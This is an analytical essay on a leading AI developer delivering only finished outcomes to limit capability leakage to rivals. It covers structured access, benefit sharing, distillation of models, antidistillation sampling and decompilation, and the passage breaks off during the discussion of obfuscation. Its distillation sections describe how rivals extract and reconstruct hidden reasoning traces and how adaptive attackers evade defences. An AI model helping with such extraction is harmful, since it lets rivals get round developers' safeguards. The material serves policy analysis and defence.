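# Delivering the benefits of advanced AI as finished outcomes rather than transferable knowledge

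## Four ways a leading AI developer could help the world

Under an outcomes-only model, a developer of very capable artificial intelligence would supply the rest of the world with finished outcomes, such as a dose of vaccine or a repaired bridge, which people can use without knowing how they were produced. The developer would keep the AI, its explanations and its methods to itself. The policy responds to an old problem, which is that helping people often involves teaching them something. A company that publishes the recipe for a drug helps patients, but it also shows every competitor something about how to make drugs.

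The policy matters most when one developer (a company, a state or a joint project) has AI that is clearly more capable than anyone else's. When this leading developer delivers a benefit, it is the supplier, and the person, firm or country that receives the benefit is the recipient. A follower is a rival trying to catch up, and the lead is the time a follower would need to match the leader's current capabilities. Even a leading developer that sincerely wants recipients to be healthier and richer has reason to fear that followers will use its help to close the gap, and that malicious users will use it to hurt people.

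The large AI companies already face something like this dilemma. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything the two companies sell and a debate about whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. Some insiders see a solution in keeping the most capable AI inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit through products in science, mathematics and business. The sources are anonymous, though, and much of their worry is that nobody can control the models, which is a different problem from rivals catching up. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Providing only finished outcomes could at best limit what outsiders do with an AI, and would do nothing about what the AI might do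 inside the company that runs it.

Withholding AI tools also has drawbacks. *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, in The New Indian Express, reports that when OpenAI limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 models to US-based partners at the government's request, the company complained that such restrictions keep the best tools from defenders and foreign partners who need them. Delivering finished outcomes is supposed to reduce this harm, since those partners would at least get what the tools can make.

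It is not clear that any developer is far enough ahead for this to matter. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* counts perhaps five to seven companies near the top. According to the article, a company with a long lead earns most by selling access to its model at a high markup, while a company with a narrow lead should consider hoarding its model and selling products. If that is right, the developer with the most to lose from teaching its rivals also has the strongest financial reason to sell access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected hoarding on other grounds, calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing."

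### Three layers of leakage

Capability leakage is the help a delivered benefit gives other people in producing such benefits, or building such an AI, without the supplier. It has three layers.

The shallowest layer is existence, the fact that a thing can be done. Every success shows this much, and in that sense every success is an existence proof. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Other companies did not get the model, but they now had reason to believe that an AI could help with a problem that hard, and to spend money on building one.

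Method is the level below existence, and means how this particular thing is done. For a drug, it includes both how to manufacture the molecule and how someone found it among the vast number that do not work. These are easy to confuse, but a rival can have the manufacturing recipe and still have no idea how to find the next drug.

The deepest layer is the general ability to solve problems of that kind repeatedly. In the extreme case, this is the leading developer's AI itself or a follower's equally good copy.

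The layer that matters depends on the recipient. Someone who wants to poison a city needs one method, while a competitor trying to catch up wants general ability and gains comparatively little from any single method. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe the same two dangers. Sharing can put dangerous systems within reach of people who will misuse them. It can also strengthen competitors at the frontier, and a tighter race may tempt every developer to skimp on safety testing. The researchers accept that either harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing.

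A follower can have a complete written method and still fail to carry it out, because the work may depend on tacit knowledge. This is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as a technician's sense that a batch is about to go wrong. A follower may also lack the necessary equipment. Dennis and colleagues note that published details of how developers train AI models often have limited practical effect, because most readers lack the computing power and data to use them. The same document might save months for a follower with large data centres but leak nothing useful to a health ministry. How much a benefit leaks therefore depends on who gets hold of it, including anyone the recipient passes it on to.

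### One malaria treatment in four forms

Suppose a leading developer's AI finds a new treatment for malaria. The AI has identified a protein that the malaria parasite cannot live without, and a molecule that disables the protein without harming the patient. The developer could share this success in four ways.

The developer could explain which protein matters in the disease, why the parasite needs it and what kind of molecule would block it. It could supply software that takes a description of a protein and proposes drug molecules to fit it. It could ship physical goods, namely the pills. Or it could provide a service, sending its own teams, human or robotic, from village to village to test people and treat the sick.

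The table gives a first guess at what each form exposes.

| Form | Existence | Method | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the mechanism | Exposed | Mostly exposed, apart from manufacturing | Little from one answer, perhaps a good deal from many |
| Drug-design program | Exposed | Open to study if the recipient holds the code | Available for use at once, within drug design |
| Pills | Exposed | A chemist can identify the molecule; the search that found it stays hidden | Almost none |
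| Treatment campaign | Exposed | Whatever staff, patients and bystanders can observe | Almost none |

All four forms of help reveal what AI can now do. If the developer's main worry is that followers will learn this, only keeping the success itself secret would help.

The program is the unusual case because it gives recipients an ability without the understanding behind it. They can use it to design drugs for other diseases, and perhaps toxins. A malicious user would gain as much from this as from the knowledge itself. A follower would gain less, unless it can reverse-engineer the program or train its own model on the outputs, a technique called distillation.

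The rows suggest that explanations and software leak the most knowledge, goods less, and services the least. This ranking is speculative and could easily be wrong. A good pharmacologist might work backwards from the molecule in a pill to the protein it acts on, and so recover most of the explanation. Staff who work on a campaign can take what they learn to another employer. A vague explanation might teach a rival less than a well-made product would. The forms that leak more also tend to cost less to deliver. Copying an explanation for a billion readers costs almost nothing, while a campaign has to reach each patient separately.

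### Use without possession

The outcomes-only model most closely resembles structured access, which Shevlane (2022) presented in *Structured Access* as an alternative to releasing AI models openly. The developer lets people use an AI without possessing it. This is possible because software is both a file that people can read and copy and a tool that does work, so a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

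Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the system and for what. For example, when OpenAI offered its early GPT-3 language models over the internet, it sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. It could also cut off customers who broke the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. Both kinds are much easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's machines.

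Shevlane argues that publishing only the harmless parts works well for facts but badly for "how to" knowledge. A state can reveal how many warheads it has and keep their locations secret, but no level of detail in "how to" knowledge gives a reader enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not run it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and could run the full model. A supplier also cannot take information back after sharing it, and recipients can pass it on.

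Sharing the explanation of the malaria mechanism or a copy of the drug-design program raises all of these problems, while supplying the pills raises them only in part. Recipients can resell pills or send them to a laboratory, but sharing pills does not create more of them, and the supplier can stop the next shipment.

By 2026, structured access had become the normal way to release the strongest models. According to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), Google opened its Gemini 4 Argon model first to selected cybersecurity workers, and Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, with extra safeguards on biology, cybersecurity and AI research in the version called Fable 5.1. Users in these arrangements still put their own questions to the AI, whereas under an outcomes-only approach the supplier would ask all the questions and hand over only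 the results.

Shevlane mentions two cases that are close to delivering finished outcomes rather than transferable knowledge. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 system's predictions of protein structures associated with COVID-19 before it had built a way for them to query the system. Some biological laboratories also make DNA to order, sending customers the molecule but keeping the machine that makes it, and they must screen each order for anything that could help to make a weapon. Proposals that AI companies sell finished services instead of model access extend the same logic.

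### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Researchers have separately studied how the gains from AI could reach countries that do not build it. Dennis and colleagues define international AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits, and divide the options into three categories. A developer or state can share development resources, such as computing power, data, skilled people and information about training. It can share access to AI systems, through applications, programming interfaces or models that anyone may download. It can also share financial proceeds, by giving away part of its profits or tax revenue. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, an earlier paper, used nearly the same categories, and newer proposals still fit them. OpenAI's policy paper on superintelligence, summarised in The Decoder's *Less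 work, equal pay*, calls for a public wealth fund, which would share proceeds, and for treating access to AI as no less basic than literacy or electricity.

Two of the four malaria forms fit this scheme. An explanation that the AI writes for a user falls under access, and so does the drug-design program. The pills and the campaign are harder to place. They are not inputs for building AI, the patient never uses an AI system, and they are not money, although money could in principle pay for them. Dennis and colleagues compare cash with goods and services in kind, and argue that recipients may value cash more than goods of equal worth because they can spend it on whatever they need most. They also cite Gavi, which subsidises vaccines for poorer countries, as a precedent for subsidising access to AI. Under an outcomes-only model, the vaccines themselves would be the shared benefit.

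The preference for cash is sensible in ordinary aid, but it looks weaker here. If the leading developer alone can make the malaria drug and does not sell it, recipients cannot buy it with any amount of cash. They could also spend the cash on chips. Dennis and colleagues count the freedom to spend shared proceeds on AI resources as useful flexibility, but a developer worried about its lead would see it as a risk to that lead. People also need reliable internet to use AI systems, though not to take a pill, and roughly a third of the world's population lacks it. Dennis and colleagues put the share of people online in 2023 at 37 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria kills the most people.

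Since 2024, people debating American AI diplomacy have also distinguished benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged, and aid money or closely monitored use of a model would normally count. Power sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the provider. Examples include giving the recipient a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), offensive military technology, or a veto over how the provider deploys its AI. The boundary is fuzzy, because a large enough irrevocable payment starts to resemble power sharing.

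Leakage and power sharing can each occur without the other. Granting a veto shifts power without teaching anyone how to build anything, and a minor trick of drug chemistry can leak without changing the balance between states. When a leak does transfer general ability, it shares power without the supplier's agreement, and the outcomes-only model tries to share benefits without this side effect. Some recipients, however, want that power. Dennis and colleagues list technological self-determination, a country's ability to shape its own AI, among the main motives for benefit sharing, and shipments of pills do nothing for it. Open release helps only in part, because, as Shevlane points out, giving everyone a technology leaves them free to use it but without a say over how others do.

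Some people would rather see the lead disappear. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends as a plan, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Capability leakage would not be a drawback under that plan, which aims partly to spread the knowledge. The case for finished outcomes therefore depends on the world being safer while one developer stays ahead. The malaria pill example does not establish this, but it could be true if, for instance, a leader with no rival close behind can slow down and test its systems properly.

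## Answers and explanations: what they teach a rival

A leading developer's explanations can pass knowledge to others in two ways. A person who reads how the malaria drug works learns something about malaria, and perhaps about drugs in general. A rival that collects a million of the AI's explanations can train its own model on them, even if none of its staff reads one, and that model can gain part of the general ability to find methods as well as the methods explained. Leaving out a dangerous detail can protect the supplier against a dangerous reader, but it does little to stop a rival from training on the explanations, because the training doesn't depend on any single answer.

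### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a weaker model, called the student, on the responses of a stronger one, called the teacher. The follower collects a large set of questions, usually in the areas where it most wants to improve, such as programming, then puts them to the teacher and stores the responses. The student learns to predict each response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its weights so that the token the teacher wrote becomes a little more probable. Formally, training seeks weights that minimize the average of −log p(y | x), where x is a question, y is the teacher's response, and p(y | x) is the probability the student gives to that response. If all goes well, the student also improves on questions that nobody put to the teacher.

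This kind of training is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems by itself and receives a reward when its solution passes a check. A teacher can also do the checking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, warns that a strong model's explanations of how it grades other models' work are useful training material.

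Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this but accuses others of abusing the technique. The dispute is about rivals who distil a model without its owner's permission.

A student model can learn much more from a reasoning trace than from an answer alone. If the answer to a geometry problem is −1/3, a student trained only on that answer has a few tokens to imitate and no information about how to reach them. A reasoning trace contains every intermediate step, including checks and corrections, and the student can learn from each token. In The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic calls transcripts of its model's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers.

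*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) compares training a model on another model's answers with training it on the full reasoning traces. The teacher was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that shows its reasoning openly, and the student was a much smaller model called Qwen. Before training, Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Training on R1's answers lowered that score to 21.6%, while training on the full traces, which averaged about 6,100 tokens each, raised it to 43.7%.

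Those "answers" probably contained more than bare results. In the one example the researchers print, which comes from a different teacher, the final answer is a short, textbook-style worked solution. If that example is typical, a tidy explanation that works well for a human reader can teach a small model poorly, because the model learns more from thousands of tokens of slow working.

### The extraction campaigns of 2026

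Rivals appear to want this data badly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories allegedly concentrated on programming, the use of software tools, and the reasoning a model needs to carry out long tasks by itself. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If so, a rival can start learning from a new model within a day of its release.

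Other American companies have reported similar campaigns. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI described a campaign in July 2026 in which more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, and said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

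These claims come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in them. In its post, Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for American export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. It describes the evidence for its accusations (network addresses, payment methods, details of the requests) but does not reproduce it, so outsiders cannot check which laboratory did what. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September that the American allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral technique.

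The fiercest argument is about Kimi K3, a very strong model that Moonshot released in July 2026. In The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios claims that Moonshot built it partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot has denied that K3 came from distillation. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claims, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

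Some evidence has come from outside the companies, but it is inconclusive. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identifies itself as Claude in a significant share of its responses. That is suspicious, but K3 could have picked up the habit from the large amount of Claude-written text on the internet. A group from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and elsewhere found that, for certain prompts, K3's outputs closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other open models, one Chinese and one American, showed no such resemblance to Claude. Even so, in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, the researchers concede that their work "cannot causally establish distillation."

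Chinese researchers have confirmed the practice by publishing descriptions of it. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 responses from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained a large Qwen model on them. American officials believe such work has done much to close the technological gap. People in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs.

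It is hard to tell who is right, because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a rival gained from them. Anthropic's post includes no test of how much the three laboratories' models improved. The 150,000 exchanges it attributes to DeepSeek are not many more than the 114,000 examples in OpenThoughts, a training set that anyone can download. The value of stolen reasoning is also uncertain. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that earlier studies conflict on whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning more when a developer uses only one of them. A capable follower might have reached the same level by reinforcement learning alone, but later and at greater cost, so distillation would still shorten the leading developer's lead.

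### What hiding the reasoning achieves

Most companies that sell access to reasoning models now hide the reasoning traces and show users only the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, directly tests how much protection this gives. The company trained two kinds of student from the same pretrained model, both on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One kind saw the teacher's exact reasoning traces, while the other saw the final responses, reasoning summaries, and interactions with software tools that a normal user sees.

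After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces usually did better, but this advantage mostly disappeared after OpenAI gave the students further reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the exact-trace students stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested and fell behind at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies this as the inference budget, the computation a model may use while it answers.

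OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit how far cyberattack skills spread. This seems right, but the study measures only what traces add to ordinary outputs. A developer that sells access to its AI also needs to know how much a student gains from ordinary outputs alone, because every customer receives them. If the students without traces could win at smaller budgets, students may learn a great deal from ordinary outputs.

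Zhang and colleagues tested whether a rival could do without the teacher's reasoning traces. They trained a model to write plausible reasoning from a question and the teacher's answer and summary, then trained a student on these reconstructions. In the March 2026 version of their paper, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the teacher, a small student scored 77.6% on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, after learning from reconstructed reasoning, and 56.8% after learning from the answers and summaries alone. This seems to seriously weaken the case for hiding traces.

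A later version of the paper uses a newer teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, and includes more comparisons. The table shows how the small Qwen student scored after learning from different material. The "weak open model" is a small model that shows its reasoning and is much less capable than the teacher on JEEBench.

| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score before training) | 71.2% | 28.3% |
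| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with R1's help | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with a weak open model's help | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |

The improvement from 19.8% to 76.0% overstates how much the student gained from the reconstructed reasoning. Qwen scored 71.2% before training, so the reconstructed reasoning added about five points. Most of the apparent gain exists because training on the answers and summaries lowered the student's score so much. R1's traces, shown in the fifth row, are free for anyone to collect, and they worked just as well on JEEBench and almost as well on MATH500. Since R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, stealing the hidden reasoning offered little advantage.

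When a developer has a clear lead, its rivals have no equally strong open model to learn from. The last two rows come closest to this case. Learning directly from the weak open model made the student worse. When the researchers instead used the weak model to help reconstruct the stronger teacher's reasoning, the student scored about ten points higher on MATH500 and twelve higher on JEEBench than when it learned from the weak model directly. Zhang and colleagues expect their technique to help most when the teacher is far ahead of anything else the rival can use.

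None of these students came close to matching the teacher, which scored 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench. Training on the reasoning reconstructed with R1's help did not improve the student's score on the programming test, which stayed at 28.9%. But the experiments were tiny. Ten thousand questions to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, and the MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 questions to 80.8% with 15,000. A laboratory with millions of exchanges and a much larger student might do better. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder, but a rival that can ask unlimited questions will still learn something.

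### Spoiled outputs and closed accounts

Hiding the traces also works only if attackers can't recover them. OpenAI tested this internally with automated attackers that adapted to its defences. Against its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with the safeguards it launched with in September, the attackers succeeded in 54.0% of attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request and 22.9% of attempts to recover it from the current one. Against GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards, those rates fell to 0.2% and 0.9%, which are impressive improvements for an internal test.

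Another approach is to let rivals have the text but make it bad for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher chooses each token. A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Under antidistillation sampling, the chance of picking a token is proportional to

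exp( log p(token) / τ + λ · Δ(token) ).

Here p is the teacher's usual probability for the token, and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much worse a student would get at a chosen task by learning that token, and λ sets how much this harm counts. The developer cannot know what student a rival will train, so it calculates Δ with a small stand-in model of its own. As a result, the teacher is more likely to choose tokens that are still reasonable to write but less useful for training a student.

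In the main example, the teacher scored 72% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and ordinary distillation produced a student that scored up to 52%. Antidistillation sampling brought the student's score down to as low as 40%, while lowering the teacher's accuracy by about 4%. Making the teacher more random, with the same loss of accuracy, left the student at 52%. Antidistillation sampling also worked when the student came from a different model family than the stand-in, which matters in practice.

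These students learned passively, but a real rival would notice that some of its data was bad and adjust. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) let the student put more weight on the most valuable examples. On two sets of mathematics problems, adaptive students recovered substantially more ability than the usual tests had suggested, even against the best available defences. The paper proposes a cheaper defence that works almost as well as the expensive ones, but concludes that "strong distillation remains difficult to stop." Zhang and colleagues add that poisoned reasoning cannot affect a rival that discards it and reconstructs the reasoning from correct answers. A developer could spoil the answers too, but that would harm its paying customers.

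The remaining defence is to find the rivals and lock them out. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in June that existing defences were insufficient. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic claimed in October to have cut the data harvested in these attacks by about 90% to 99%, while wrongly flagging less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It did this by restricting the movement of reasoning data between accounts, blocking attempts at extraction, and banning tens of thousands of accounts.

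That figure warrants caution. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that it rests on internal evaluations and that Anthropic admits it does not know how long the defences will hold. A company can only count the extraction it detects, so a rival that learned to hide better would appear to have stopped. Most importantly, the figure refers to reasoning data. Rivals can still collect answers, which OpenAI's study and the reconstruction experiments both suggest are worth having. The safeguards also affect legitimate users. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that the safeguards block, and some developers have had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions.

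All of these defences are meant to distinguish customers from rivals who ask similar questions. If the supplier delivers only outcomes, this problem does not arise, because only the supplier questions the AI. The supplier might still publish some explanations, such as how the malaria drug works or a proof from an unreleased model, but it would keep the reasoning traces. Rivals could train on whatever it published, although a few hundred polished texts would probably not teach a model much. In the experiments with GPT-5.4 mini, even 5,000 questions left the small student slightly worse at mathematics than before. Larger students may learn from less, so this is only weak evidence that a supplier could share many explanations without giving away much general ability, provided that it decides what to explain.

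### Can an explanation be safe to read?

Choosing the questions does not solve the problem of what readers learn. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful purposes as well as good ones. He points to quantum mechanics, which helped produce semiconductors and much of modern materials science, but also nuclear weapons. On this view, people cannot have the benefits without the dangers, because both come from the same facts about nature. An AI that never says anything malicious could still be dangerous if it explained the world well enough.

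I think the important word is "deep," and the malaria treatment shows why. The fact that a certain protein keeps the parasite alive is narrow, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it except to attack the parasite. The reason the drug disables that protein and spares the patient's own is more general, because it concerns how molecules and proteins fit together. A full theory of how to design a molecule that shuts down any chosen protein would help treat thousands of diseases, but it would work equally well on proteins that people need to stay alive. An explanation that helps cure more diseases is therefore likely to make more harm possible too. This fits Shevlane's observation that "how to" knowledge has no level of detail that allows only the good uses.

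OpenAI warns that a student model trained on many harmless answers about programming and defensive security may pick up skills that also work for attacks. Checking each answer for danger would not prevent this, because each one may be harmless on its own. Anthropic claims to have seen a case of this kind of transfer, alleging that the Chinese company Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3. An American government assessment described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

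However, Nielsen's argument shows only that the same knowledge can heal and harm, not which it will do more of. Defenders read explanations too, and a theory of protein design would also help them make antidotes. How much an explanation adds also depends on what readers could already find out. And the argument is mainly about people who want to do damage. A follower has little use for the biology of malaria, but would find it very useful to know why a large training run failed or how to get more out of a given number of chips, even though such explanations sound much less dangerous. A supplier worried about both kinds of reader would need to withhold different explanations from each.

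### Laser builders and a patient tutor

People can also understand how something works without being able to make it. The classic evidence is *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), which followed British laboratories as they tried to copy a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. The laser sent a strong electrical discharge through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, and scientists soon published descriptions of how it worked.

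Collins found no laboratory that built a working laser from written sources alone. All those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Consulting a go-between who knew the literature but had never made the laser work did not help. Even with a knowledgeable and willing informant, success usually took an extended period of visits and phone calls, and some laboratories still failed. These were professional physicists, so the obstacle was not a lack of education. In a later study, Collins watched a physicist who had already built one such laser struggle to get a second, very similar one to work.

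The wires connecting one of the electrical components to the laser had to be short, or the discharge would go wrong. Some early builders kept them short only because they were copying a design that did so. They did not realise that the length mattered, so they could hardly have included it in written instructions.

If Collins's findings apply here, Nielsen's worry is less urgent, because most readers could not use a published explanation to carry out a dangerous process, at least not quickly. But the study covered only a few laboratories and one temperamental device. The written sources were journal articles, which are short and leave out a lot, and some of the scientists were competing and did not volunteer everything they knew. A long manual by a patient and honest author might have worked better. The obstacle was also temporary, since laboratories with the right contacts learned to build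 the laser.

An AI tutor would supply much of what those contacts supplied. It could answer questions at any hour for months and look at photographs of the equipment. Collins's physicists often did not know which questions to ask, but a good tutor would raise those questions itself and ask for measurements the learner had not thought to take. It might also have solved the problem of the wires. The effect of a long wire on a fast electrical discharge is standard physics, so an AI that understood the laser well enough could have worked out that the length mattered, even if no builder had ever noticed. Some of what experts call tacit knowledge may be knowledge that nobody has worked out yet.

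Still, a tutor that has read everything about lasers but never built one resembles Collins's unhelpful go-betweens. Whether it did better would depend on how much it could infer from theory and how much it had learned from real experiments, including failed ones. A leading developer whose AI runs its own laboratories would have records of such experiments, and a tutor trained on them would be far more useful than any library. Even with that tutor, a learner would have to practise work that requires steady hands and obtain any missing machines.

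Tacit knowledge is a poor safeguard in AI development. Much of the work happens on computers, where a tutor can read the same code, error messages and measurements as the learner, and can often try a fix itself. Little of it depends on how something looks or feels. The followers that a leading developer fears most already have skilled engineers and large data centres, so they may lack only the hints that a tutor could give in an afternoon. I therefore expect the need for tacit knowledge to slow a would-be poisoner much more than a rival AI company.

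A tutor also gives rivals a source of training data, which publishing only selected explanations mostly avoids. To be useful, a tutor has to let learners choose the questions and give them long, detailed help with each step, so a rival posing as a learner could save the lessons and train a model on them. A developer that wanted to teach the world about malaria while protecting its lead should therefore publish a textbook rather than open a tutoring service, even though many people would learn less from the textbook.

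## Software: delivered code, hosted programs and security fixes

A supplier can also help people by giving them a program, which works whether or not its users understand it. How much a rival can learn from the program depends largely on how much of it the recipient holds.

Source code, the text that programmers write, reveals the most about how a program works. It includes the names the author chose for each quantity, comments on the difficult steps, and the structure of the whole program. A competent programmer can usually work out the method from the code, change it and reuse it in other software. An AI might write code that humans find hard to follow, but a rival could ask its own AI to explain it.

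Many companies deliver a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. The recipient can still copy it, run it without the supplier's knowledge and spend years reverse-engineering it.

With hosted software, the program stays on the supplier's machines and the user receives only results. The user has no code to copy but can still learn from how the program behaves. For example, a customer could work out a hosted payroll service's tax bands by submitting a thousand invented employees and comparing the payslips. Distillation does this with a whole AI model, by training another model on its outputs. A supplier that hosts the software can see such unusual requests and close the account, which it couldn't do if it had handed over a copy.

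### Reading a compiled program

A compiler translates source code into the simple instructions that a processor carries out. It discards what the processor does not need, including comments, most names and much of the information about what each number represents. Most compilers also optimise the program, rearranging it to run faster, for instance by merging two functions into one. Many different source programs can produce the same instructions, so nobody can recover the original text with certainty.

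Decompilation attempts to turn a compiled program back into source code. A tool first lists the program's instructions, then works out which of them form loops and which memory locations act as variables, and finally writes code in a language such as C that should do the same thing. Traditional tools produce code that is hard to read, partly because they give variables meaningless names. A language model trained on a lot of business software can help by inferring, for example, that a function multiplying hours by a rate is probably calculating pay.

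Researchers often judge decompilation by recompiling the recovered code and checking whether it passes the original program's tests. *ReF Decompile* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that its model passed on 61.4% of attempts at a standard set of 164 short C functions, each compiled at four levels of optimisation. The pass rate was about 85% without optimisation and about 52% at the two highest levels. Later that year, *SK²Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to recover a function's structure and another to restore its names, and reported a 21.6% gain over GPT-5 mini on the same kind of test.

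These scores could overstate or understate the risk to a supplier. The test functions are short and self-contained, whereas a commercial program may have many thousands of functions that depend on one another. But a rival who wants to learn a method does not need a complete working copy. A rough reading of the one important function may be enough, and the rival can also run the program and watch what it does. Newer general models are also much stronger than those in these tests. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, a robotics executive with a hobbyist's interest in security, used an OpenAI model to find a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a popular operating system, in two hours. Justicz now recommends aiming a powerful model at any unaudited "code or binary" (a binary is a compiled program). He found the flaw in code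 that anyone can read, so it is weak evidence about decompilation, but a supplier would still be unwise to expect compilation alone to keep a valuable method secret for long.

### Can code be unreadable and still work?

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Commercial tools do this by adding pointless steps and complicating the program's structure, which slows a reader down but doesn't guarantee that the program will stay hard to understand. Cryptographers have looked for a method that provides this guarantee.

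The ideal is a black box. Someone who holds the obfuscated program should learn nothing from its code that they could not learn by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. To make this precise, let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P. It must compute the same results as P without being vastly longer or slower. And for every efficient attacker A who reads O(P), there must be an efficient simulator S that can only run P from outside, such that

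| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1] | is negligible.

Here "1" means yes to some question about P, such as whether it uses a particular trick. S^P means S can query P and is given its length, but has no access to its code. If the two probabilities are always nearly equal, having the code gives the attacker no real advantage. A supplier with such an obfuscator could distribute programs that reveal no more than hosted ones do.

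*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2001) proved that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than a black box, which shows only inputs and outputs. The proof relies on the fact that people can feed code into another program, which they cannot do with a black box.

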